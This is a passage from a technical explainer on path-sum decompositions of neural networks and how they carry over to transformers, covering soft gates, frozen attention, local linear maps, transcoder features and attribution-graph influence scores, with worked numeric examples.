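| | Deletion | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.148 |

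The selected unit sets had the best insertion score each time but never the best deletion score. On CIFAR-10, using all the active units gave a much better deletion score, possibly because a selected set identifies pixels that are enough for the right answer but misses others that would also be enough. The network can then still get the right answer after the first group is deleted.

The results also depend on the depth and width settings. With a small depth, a large width made the heat maps worse because it included less important units, but with a large depth, more width could improve them.

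Lim and colleagues separated a fox's eyes from its ears by starting from one top-layer unit at a time. In a photograph of a mantis that the network labelled a prison, the map for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. They found that the rule repeatedly picked the same units for images of one class and quite different units for another, even for huskies and red foxes. They take this as evidence that each class has its own path, but the rule scores units by their share for the chosen class, so some of that separation comes from the rule itself.

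### Softening the gates

Another approach keeps all the units but changes how the explanation treats gates. Near a border, a tiny change in the input can switch a gate, which adds a large group of paths to the slope or removes one from it. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, therefore replace the hard gate with a number between 0 and 1 in the backward pass that computes the explanation. The forward pass, and so the network's output, stays the same. They call the result a soft pullback, and an earlier version called it an excitation pullback.

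For a ReLU with pre-activation z, the soft gate is Φ(z/τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. The temperature τ sets how soft the gate is, and the experiments used τ = 0.6. At (1, −0.4) in the example, the pre-activation of g1 is −0.2, so g1 is off and the slope is (−3, 0). The soft gate of g1 is Φ(−0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.37, and the other three soft gates are at least 0.99. Multiplying each path's weight by the soft gates along it and summing over paths gives a slope of about (−3.72, −1.47). This lies between (−3, 0) and the slope on the other side of the border, (−5, −4).

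The softened sum is no longer exact. Multiplying the new slope by the input gives about −3.13, while the output is −3.

If the pre-activations around an input follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the soft gate equals the probability that the unit is on. If they are also independent, the soft slope approximates the average slope near the input. Independence fails here, as in the spin-glass model, because earlier layers determine later ones. Satkiewicz and colleagues use the independence assumption as motivation and do not prove that it holds in trained networks.

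The table compares the ordinary gradient and the soft pullback on three of the measures from a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Infidelity is the squared error in using the heat map to predict how the class score changes when random noise replaces square patches of the image. Focus is higher when the map concentrates on the parts of a mosaic that show the right class. Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under a small change to the image. PVT is a transformer for images.

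| Network | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.3 → 6.0 | 0.634 → 0.746 | 0.952 → 0.119 |
| VGG-11 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 0.544 → 0.614 | 0.898 → 0.212 |
| PVT | 8.9 → 6.3 | 0.557 → 0.617 | 1.034 → 1.066 |

For the two ReLU networks, the gradient is the exact slope of the path sum, but it predicted the effect of changing a patch much less well than the inexact soft version did. The slope is exact only within one linear region, and replacing a patch probably crosses many borders between regions, which would explain the worse predictions.

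Satkiewicz and colleagues also replaced gradients with soft pullbacks in three other procedures. Across the three networks, results improved in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened in seven and showed no clear difference in seven. One of the procedures changes the image in five small steps that raise the score of a chosen class, and it often produced recognisable features. With ten steps, it drew ostrich necks and beaks into photographs without ostriches. These pictures show what would raise the ostrich score, but they don't explain why the network labelled the original photographs as it did. In ResNet-50, the procedure's maps for the right class and for a random class had a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.002 for the gradient version. Satkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to visual features that classes share.

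Softening gives more relative weight to "strong" paths, whose units are well above their thresholds. Satkiewicz and colleagues infer from the improved scores that an important part of the network's computation runs along these paths. The scores are weak evidence for this because any smoothing of the slope might improve them. The researchers also conjecture that the strong paths are mostly set early in training, which they leave to future work. The gate-copying experiments by Lakshminarayanan and Singh are a reason for caution about this conjecture, because gates copied later in training gave higher accuracy.

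### Linear regions as the unit of explanation

We could also explain an output by describing the whole linear region around the input instead of selecting paths. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that each linear region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape defined by a list of linear inequalities. At (1, −1) in the example, there are four inequalities, one per unit, but two of them, 2·x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 + 2·x2 < 0, imply the others. The explanation is the slope (−5, −4) and the two conditions under which it holds. In a network with millions of units, the list of conditions is too long to read, just like the list of paths.

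*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed regions as the basic thing to interpret, in place of single units or directions (weighted combinations of units). Both units and directions are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The paper treats regions as the atoms of a network and groups of regions as its molecules, and makes three predictions:

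- A polysemantic direction passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning.
- The borders between regions reflect borders between meanings.
- Regions determine where a direction still has its usual meaning and where it has left the range seen in practice.

Its experiments on image classifiers measured the density of borders between the activations for different images, and how that density changes when an activation vector is scaled up or down. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling crosses no borders because the regions are cones, so this second measurement depends on the biases. For language, the paper clustered texts using GPT-2 small, an early language model. GPT-2 uses GELU, which has no hard on/off state, so its regions exist only approximately.

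The mathematics of the path sum doesn't imply that meaning changes at a border, so the second prediction is purely empirical. The lens also needs a rule for grouping regions, because a large network has so many regions that two photographs will rarely fall in the same one. Interpretability researchers have since worked mostly with sparse features, including the transcoder features in transformer circuits, instead of regions.

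### Contribution and the effect of deletion

Explanations are often meant to tell us whether removing a path that contributes a lot would change the output a lot. We can read this off the path sum only if the other gates stay as they are. At (1, −1), the four paths through h2 add up to −4 − 2 + 2 + 1 = −3, so removing them should raise the output from −1 to 2. When we set h2 to zero, no other gate changes, g1 and g2 are both 2, and the output is 2·2 − 2 = 2, as expected.

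If h1 is set to zero instead, the output should fall to −3, because the four paths through h1 add up to 2. But the input to g1 becomes 0 − 1 = −1, so g1 switches off, while g2 is 1. The output therefore stays at −1.

| Input | What we remove | Contribution of its paths | Output expected from the path sum | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | h2 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | h1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
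| (1, 0) | h2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Connection from h2 to g1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The last row has the opposite error. At (1, 0), g1 is off, so every path through the connection from h2 to g1 is inactive and contributes nothing. But h2 keeps g1 off, and removing the connection switches g1 on and raises the output from −3 to −1. Inhibition of this kind never appears among the active paths.

The path sum predicts the effects of small changes better. At (1, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 2. Lowering h2 from 2 to 1 raises the output from −3 to −2, as the path sum predicts. At that point g1 switches on, and lowering h2 from 1 to 0 raises the output by 3.

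Removing a single path is harder still, because paths share connections. The path x1 → h2 → g1 → y has the largest weight in magnitude in the example, −4, and subtracting its term at (1, −1) would give an output of 3. To remove the path from the network, we have to cut one of its three connections, which also cuts other paths. The output becomes 2 if we cut the first connection, 1 if we cut the second and −3 if we cut the third.

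All three approaches have this problem. Lim and colleagues' insertion and deletion scores measure the effect of changing pixels, not of deleting the selected units. At (1, −1), their rule selects h1 and g1 as the evidence for a high output, yet deleting h1 leaves the output unchanged. Soft gates include units just below their threshold, but deleting one unit can move another much further than that. At (1, 0), with τ = 0.6, the soft gate of g1 is only about 0.05. The softened paths through h2 add up to about −2.2, while deleting h2 changes the output by 4.

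The path sum stops being reliable at the border of a region. If we treat (h1, h2) as the input to the rest of the network, the only border among positive values is the line h1 = h2. Setting h2 to zero moves (2, 1) to (2, 0), on the same side, so the path sum still predicts the output correctly. Setting h1 to zero moves it to (0, 1), across the line, and the prediction fails. In a large network, a deletion can cross thousands of such borders, so it is usually easier to delete the unit and run the network again.

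## Which parts of the path sum survive in a transformer?

The path sum for ReLU networks depends on gates that are either on or off. Transformers also contain attention and normalisation, and many have no ReLU units. We can still write a transformer's output on any single input exactly as a sum of end-to-end terms. But the factors that depend on the input change whenever the input changes slightly, so the sum no longer gives the slope of the output. There also seems to be no path-norm that covers attention.

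### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back, as a skip connection does. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

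Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, using a different matrix for each. It then scores the current position and every earlier one by the inner product of the current position's query and the scored position's key. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1, called the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

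An MLP layer is a network with one hidden layer, applied to each position separately. Most papers call its hidden units neurons. Before each layer, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned scales. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

### The path expansion

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small transformers without MLP layers, and left biases and layer normalisation out of the formulas. Take a model with one attention layer. Let e[j] be the embedding at position j, A[h,i,j] the attention that head h at position i gives to position j, V[h] and O[h] the head's value and output matrices, and U the unembedding. Then

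```
logits at i = U·( e[i] + sum over h, j of A[h,i,j]·O[h]·V[h]·e[j] )
            = U·e[i] + sum over h, j of A[h,i,j]·(U·O[h]·V[h])·e[j]
```

The second line is the path expansion. Its first term is the direct path from the current token to the output, which can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each other term is a route from the token at position j through head h. With 12 heads and a text of 100 tokens, the last position has 1 + 12·100 = 1,201 terms.

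If we run the model once, record the attention patterns and hold them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention patterns. It lets us study where a head attends separately from what it does with the token there.

This separation explains a kind of mistake in one-layer models. If a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because what it adds to the logits depends only on the token it attends to, here "keep". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the matrices.

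With two attention layers, a route can also pass through one head in each. The weight matrix of such a route is the product of the two heads' matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their patterns. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 routes, before we count positions. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much the longer routes matter without listing them:

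1. Run the model and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns, but add nothing from the heads to the stream. This leaves only the direct path. Save what each head would have added.
3. Run it again and add the outputs saved in the previous step. This includes all routes through at most one head.
4. Repeat to include routes through two heads, and so on.

The drop in loss at each step measures the marginal benefit of allowing one more head per route. In their two-layer model, routes through two heads had a small effect. They speculate that such routes matter more in larger models.

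They credit the expansion to Dong and colleagues, who derived the same structure in 2021 while studying what attention networks can express. Veit, Wilber and Belongie had already applied the idea to residual networks in 2016. They described a network with n skip connections as a collection of 2^n paths, since a signal can go through each block or around it, and argued that the relatively short paths contribute most of the gradient during training.

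### Gates and frozen attention

A transformer's path expansion has the same form as a ReLU network's sum over active paths. Each term is a product of fixed weights and factors that depend on the input. A frozen attention weight takes the place of a ReLU gate.

| | ReLU network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A route passes through | single units | heads and layers |
| Fixed part of a term | a number, the path weight | a matrix, the product of weight matrices |
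| Factors that depend on the input | gates, either 0 or 1 | attention weights between 0 and 1, plus the factors for neurons and normalisation |
| Terms equal to zero | every term with a gate off | none because of attention, since softmax weights are never exactly 0 |

This example uses a transformer whose vectors have only one number. The current token has the embedding 1 and an earlier token has the embedding 2. One head gives each token an attention weight of 0.5 and multiplies the average by 3. A single ReLU neuron then takes the stream as input with weight 1 and adds its result back with weight 2. The transformer has no normalisation, and its output is the final value of the stream.

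| Path | Product | Term |
|---|---|---|
| current token → output | 1 | 1 |
| current token → head → output | 1 · 0.5 · 3 | 1.5 |
| earlier token → head → output | 2 · 0.5 · 3 | 3 |
| current token → neuron → output | 1 · 1 · 2 | 2 |
| current token → head → neuron → output | 1 · 0.5 · 3 · 1 · 2 | 3 |
| earlier token → head → neuron → output | 2 · 0.5 · 3 · 1 · 2 | 6 |
| Sum | | 16.5 |

Running the model gives the same result. The stream is 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 after the head, and the neuron adds 2·5.5 = 11.

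If we change the neuron's input weight from 1 to −1, its pre-activation becomes −5.5 and its gate switches off. The three paths through the neuron vanish, and the output drops to 5.5. Attention can't remove paths in this way, because when the weight on one token comes close to 0, the weight on the other comes close to 1.

### Where the slope goes wrong

In a ReLU network, the frozen sum gives the true gradient inside a linear region because the gates are constant there.

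GELU, the activation function in many transformers, is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal CDF used for soft gates in the previous section. We can treat Φ(z) as a gate between 0 and 1, but the gate changes with z, so by the product rule the derivative is the gate plus z times the slope of Φ. At z = 1, the gate is 0.841 and the derivative is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. At z = −1, the gate is 0.159 and the derivative is 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083, so holding the gate fixed gives a derivative with the wrong sign.

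Attention has the same problem. In the example above, suppose the head scores each token by its embedding and adds 1 for the current token. Both scores are then 2, so both attention weights are 0.5. If the earlier token's embedding rises from 2 to 2.1, the frozen sum predicts an output of 16.95. But the token's score also rises, which increases its attention weight to about 0.525 and the output to about 17.20. The true slope at 2 is 6.75, compared with 4.5 for the frozen sum.

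*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives an exact expression for what is lost by freezing one head's attention weights. Changing one token's vector can alter the head's query, that token's key, or both, and so change the attention weights. The query term contains the attention-weighted covariance of the token vectors, which measures how much the vectors being averaged differ. If a head puts all its attention on one token, this covariance is zero. The error from freezing can therefore be small for a sharply focused head and large for one that averages over very different tokens.

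Normalisation is the clearest case. RMSNorm turns the vector (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4), because its root mean square is 5. Doubling the vector to (2, 14) also doubles the divisor, so the result doesn't change. If the divisor were frozen at 5, the result would double.

Elhage and colleagues merge all of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, except for the division. The division scales every path through that normalisation by the same factor, which varies from input to input. This makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

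These factors all vary continuously, so a transformer with softmax attention has no linear regions. The frozen sum is guaranteed to be correct only at the input where we froze it.

### What freezing hides

Freezing the attention patterns also hides why a head attends where it does. The reason can matter a lot, as it does for the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. When the current token has already appeared in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's probability. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head attends to "Potter".

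To find "Potter", the induction head depends on a first-layer head that copies information about each token to the next position, so the key at "Potter" carries the information that "Harry" came before it. But in the frozen sum, the induction head's term runs directly from "Potter" to the output. The first-layer head affected only where the induction head attended, and this effect doesn't appear in any term. Inhibition in ReLU networks is missing from the path sum in the same way, as when h2 keeps g1 off in the earlier example.

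The true gradient isn't always better here. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends almost entirely to one token, small changes in the scores barely change the softmax output. The gradient with respect to the key is then small, even though the key determined where the head attended.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a second path expansion for the scores that go into the softmax. The query and the key are each a sum over paths, so each score is a sum over pairs of paths, one for the query and one for the key. For an induction head, the important pair is the direct path from the current token, for the query, and the path from the token before "Potter" through the first-layer head, for the key. The softmax itself still has to be treated separately.

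### Why the expansion stopped at MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues describe leaving them out as a major weakness of their work. We can linearise an MLP layer on one input by freezing the factor Φ(z) in GELU(z) = zΦ(z), just as we can linearise attention by freezing the attention weights, although Elhage and colleagues say that GELU prevents this. In both cases, the frozen values stop being correct when the input changes.

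Frozen attention patterns and frozen neurons differ more in what we can learn from them. A frozen attention pattern shows which tokens a head used, and the head's matrices show what it did with them. A frozen neuron is useful in the same way only if we know what makes it respond. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding this out. Neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, but they found it hard to form hypotheses about the others.

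For a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, they did give a partial expansion. Let R be the matrix of the neurons' incoming weights. The pre-activations at position i are

```
z at i = R·e[i] + sum over h, j of A[h,i,j]·(R·O[h]·V[h])·e[j]
```

The same path expansion, applied to neurons instead of logits, shows how much each token raises or lowers a neuron's input, directly or through a head. Multiplying the unembedding by the neurons' outgoing weights gives each neuron's effect on every logit. Only the activation function lies between these two linear parts. In deeper models, we would have to follow neurons into other neurons and understand many of them. Researchers have since replaced the neurons with the sparser features of transcoders, which the next section covers.

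### One linear map for each input

Freezing everything non-linear gives one linear map for the whole model on one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed such maps for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other families of open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The models' weights and outputs stay the same. Golden changes only the gradient computation, which treats three things as constants:

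- the attention patterns
- the divisors in the normalisation layers
- the non-linear factor in each activation function

The gradient then consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing gives the model's final output vector. Each matrix is the sum of all the frozen paths from its token, computed without listing them. In the six-path example, each matrix is a single number, 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 3 = 7.5 for the current token and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 for the earlier one, so the output is 7.5·1 + 4.5·2 = 16.5.

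At 32-bit precision, the standard deviation of the error was about a millionth of the output's. The later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gives a relative error below 10^−13 at double precision. The ordinary gradient, computed with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output.

This accuracy shows that the calculation is correct, but not that the maps are informative. For any nonzero input vector and any output vector, infinitely many matrices turn one into the other. The linear map in a ReLU network is unique because it has to match the function throughout a region, but in a transformer it only has to match at a single point, so the choice of what to freeze determines the map. For example, the activation in Llama 3 multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. Golden freezes one, but freezing the other would give different matrices and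 the same output.

Golden's evidence that the maps are informative is that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and many of these directions correspond to recognisable tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.1 8B predicted "Golden", and the leading directions in later layers corresponded to tokens such as "bridge" and "Golden". The leading directions in early layers were unintelligible.

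Golden also used a map from one prompt to steer the model on another. With a map computed for a phrase about the Golden Gate Bridge, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the bridge. These were pilot tests on single prompts.

Golden states that the matrices may be extremely different a short distance away from the input. He considers this less of a problem for language models, because they only receive the embeddings of actual tokens. But replacing even one token moves the input a long way, so we would need to recompute the matrices for each new prompt. The Jacobian lens, which *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses, instead averages the ordinary gradient from an intermediate layer over many tokens to get a single matrix, which it uses to turn the model's internal vectors into words.

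### Exact sums with different answers

Two methods that freeze the same quantities can divide the output differently, even if the parts add up to it exactly in both. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention weights and neuron activations, splits each vector in the residual stream into one part per input token, and carries these parts through the model. At the end, the parts add up to the model's output.

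Hong and colleagues' method differs from the path sum in the MLP layers, where it divides each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax over their contributions to the pre-activation. In the six-path example, the current token contributes 2.5 to the neuron's pre-activation of 5.5 and the earlier token contributes 3. The path sum divides the neuron's output of 11 in proportion to these contributions, into 5 and 6, while the softmax rule gives about 4.15 and 6.85.

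| Method | Current token | Earlier token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path sum | 7.5 | 9 | 16.5 |
| Softmax rule | 6.65 | 9.85 | 16.5 |

Under the softmax rule, each part's share of an active neuron is always positive, even if the part lowered the neuron's pre-activation. The shares therefore no longer follow from the network's weights, and experiments are needed to show whether the result is still useful.

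In one test, Hong and colleagues gave models a question together with false information, then hid the tokens that their method identified as the cause of the error. For Llama-2-7b on one set of factual questions, accuracy was 57.5 percent without the false information, 10.2 percent with it and 43.1 percent after hiding those tokens. Hiding the same number of tokens chosen by an earlier method gave 25.7 percent. Hong and colleagues' method did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. These results support using the method to find influential tokens, but they don't show that it divides the output correctly.

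Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to recover the influence that frozen attention leaves out. They write attention and MLP layers in one form, as values weighted by a selection. The softmax selects among positions in attention, and the activation function selects among neurons in an MLP layer. They hold the selections at their values from one run and trace credit for a logit backwards from the output to the tokens. At each head, they send a third of the credit back through the value, a third through the key and a third through the query, so a head that only influenced where another head attended can receive credit.

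The equal thirds are a convention, and the credits are no longer terms in an exact sum over paths. Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other choices, and compare the credits with experiments that change the model's internal signals. One comparison uses prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads involved in this task. For three known connections among them, the expected type of head appeared in at least 95 percent of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better.

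Credit isn't the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, with or without the task. When Chen and colleagues switched to control prompts without the task, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components barely changed. They interpret the first-layer components as roughly a constant bias. The path sum for a single prompt can't show which contributions depend on the task, so prompts have to be compared.

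### Is there a path-norm for attention?

Part of the path-norm theory still holds for the MLP layers alone. The slope of GELU is never steeper than about 1.13, so the L1 path-norm, multiplied by 1.13 for each hidden layer, bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network of GELU units. But rescaling a GELU unit changes the function, so the path-norm loses its main advantage over other measures.

Attention is harder, because the factors that multiply its paths can change arbitrarily fast. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose every weight in a head is 1, so a token's score is its embedding times the current token's embedding. If the current embedding is 0 and the earlier one is M, both scores are 0, each token gets half the attention, and the head returns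 M/2. If we raise the current embedding slightly, the earlier token's score rises M times as fast, and the head's output rises at a rate of 0.5 + M²/4. This slope is 25.5 for M = 10 and 2,500.5 for M = 100, and it grows without bound as M increases.

The weights are the same in both cases, so no number computed from the weights alone, such as the path-norm, can bound the slope for all inputs. Layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors that reach a head, which could make a finite bound possible for the head itself. But the slope of normalisation is unbounded, because dividing a very small vector by its size magnifies small changes. An alternative is to change the architecture. The review gives a bound for a variant called L2 self-attention that doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, although it still grows with the length of the text.

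A path-norm for attention would also have to handle a different symmetry. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes rotating a head's value and output matrices together without changing what the head computes, and doing the same with its query and key matrices. Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, with value weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1). The two paths through the head have weights 1 and −1, so the head's output is always zero and the sum of absolute path weights is 2. Rotating the internal dimensions by 45 degrees gives value weights (√2, 0) and output weights (0, −√2). The output is still zero, but the sum of absolute path weights falls from 2 to 0.

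A sum over a head's individual dimensions depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. The path expansion avoids this by treating each head's output and value matrices as one product, which stays the same when that basis is rotated. A path-norm for attention would need to do something similar.

Existing generalisation bounds for transformers don't use paths. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) describes the main earlier bounds as based on fixed limits on matrix norms. One of them also multiplies factors across layers, much as the product of layer norms does for ReLU networks.

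The path-norm theory of Gonon and colleagues doesn't cover attention. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, published in September 2026, still deals only with ReLU networks. Its software computes the path-lifting and its derivatives for toy examples, but computing them for large networks remains a problem.

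## What do transcoder circuits share with the path sum, and could path measures help them?

In a transformer, the path sum is hardest to use in the MLP layers. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and smooth activation functions such as GELU have no on/off gates. Transcoders avoid both problems by approximating an MLP layer with a wider ReLU network whose units are easier to interpret. Paths through this network have fixed weights and gates of 0 or 1, so parts of the path theory may apply to them.

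### From neurons to features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a method for tracing circuits with transcoders. A transcoder has one hidden layer, whose ReLU units they call features. It takes the MLP layer's input x and computes

```
activations = ReLU(E·x + b)
output      = D·activations + c
```

Each row of E is a feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature responds. Each column of D is a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token.

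To check whether the features mean anything, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder for Pythia-410M, a small language model, mixed with 50 from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a similar network that reconstructs a layer's activations instead of imitating what the layer does. Without knowing which network each feature came from, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

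Suppose that feature s is in one layer and feature t in a later one. Feature s adds its decoder vector to the stream, and t takes the inner product of the stream with its encoder vector. At the same token, s therefore contributes

(activation of s) × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

to the pre-activation of t. The second factor, called a virtual weight, depends only on the trained weights. The activation of s is in turn its gate times a sum of contributions from earlier layers and a bias. If we keep substituting, each route to the output contributes an input value, times the virtual weights along the route, times the gates. The product of virtual weights corresponds to an entry of the path-lifting, and the gates correspond to the path-activation matrix. If a route passes through an attention head, the head's matrices join the fixed factor and its frozen attention weight joins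 the factor that depends on the input.

We can use the fixed factor to study all inputs at once. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would too. We can answer this from the virtual weights without running any prompts. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames of this kind.

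To find a circuit on one prompt, the transcoder method starts from a chosen feature, lists the largest contributions to it, extends each one backwards, and keeps only the strongest paths at every step. This search can miss an effect spread over many weak paths.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs of all the active features on a prompt, using a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The features use JumpReLU, which returns its input if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise, so the gates are still 0 or 1. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

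Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's output gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with a confidence below 80 percent. Even so, the replacement model disagreed with the original too often to be used as a direct substitute.

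They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the original run, and at each layer and token it adds the difference between the MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's. On that prompt, it reproduces the original model's output exactly.

The nodes of the attribution graph are active features, token embeddings, errors and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from node s to node t is the activation of s times a weight that sums all the routes between them through attention heads and skip connections. This sum is the path expansion with frozen attention, and a backward pass from t computes it without listing the routes. The edges are linear because the only remaining non-linearities are the features' own thresholds. The edges into a feature add up to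 its pre-activation, and effects that pass through other features are paths of several edges.

An error node represents the transcoder's reconstruction error at one layer and token. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches it stops there.

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main routes, one from each of the last three words of the name. For example, features for "Digital" feed features that promote an acronym starting with D, and these feed features that promote "DAG".

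### The influence calculation is a path-norm with normalised edges

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each one influences the output:

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with one row per target and one column per source.
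3. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)^(−1) − I, where I is the identity matrix.

Each entry of A² sums the strengths of all two-edge paths from a source node to a target node, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops, and B holds the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes.

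If we skip step 2 and use a ReLU network's weights as the edges, B gives the L1 path-norm. In the example network, the entries from x1 and x2 to the output are 9 and 6, which sum to the path-norm of 15. The forward pass on an input of ones gives the same total without a matrix inverse.

The attribution graph differs from this in that its edges include activations, it leaves out inactive features, and it normalises. We can see the effect on the example network at (1, −1), treating the hidden units as features.

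| Target | Edges | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 from x1, 1 from x2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| h2 | 2 from x1, −1 from x2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| g1 | 2 from h1, −1 from h2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| g2 | 2 from h1, 1 from h2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| y | 2 from g1, −3 from g2 | 2/5, 3/5 |

The influence on y is 2/5 for g1 and 3/5 for g2, then 2/3 for h1 and 1/3 for h2, and finally 5/9 for x1 and 4/9 for x2. The inputs' influences add up to 1, as they would in any network, because normalisation divides all of each node's influence among the nodes that feed it. In an attribution graph, the influences of the embeddings and the error nodes add up to 1. Ameisen and colleagues call the embeddings' share the replacement score. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

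Normalisation also changes the ranking of paths. The path x1 → h1 → g1 → y adds 2 to the output and has strength 1/2 · 2/3 · 2/5 ≈ 0.13, while x1 → h1 → g2 → y adds −1 and has strength 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/5 = 0.2. The path through g1 is weaker because g1's inputs, 2 and −1, partly cancel, and the normalisation divides by the sum of their absolute values, 3, rather than by g1's value, 1. A path's strength shrinks in this way at every unit whose inputs cancel. The path-norm explodes in deep image classifiers, and this shrinking keeps the normalised totals from doing the same, but they no longer bound how far the output can change.

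### How well influence matches interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested the scores on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn and measuring how the other features in the original model responded. The rank correlation between the graph's influence and the measured effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted the change in the model's next-token probabilities better than a feature's direct edges to the output or its activation did.

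This is good evidence that the scores pick out features that matter, but the test was limited. The experiments froze the attention patterns and compared only the sizes of effects, not their signs. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that, under these conditions, an intervention is almost guaranteed to confirm a direct edge. The informative result is whether the effect then continues through further features as the graph predicts.

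For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

They also applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, which makes long routes in a graph less reliable than short ones.

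In the example network, a unit's influence may not match the effect of deleting it. At (1, −1), h1 has twice the influence of h2, but deleting h1 leaves the output unchanged, while deleting h2 raises it by 3.

### What a path bound could add

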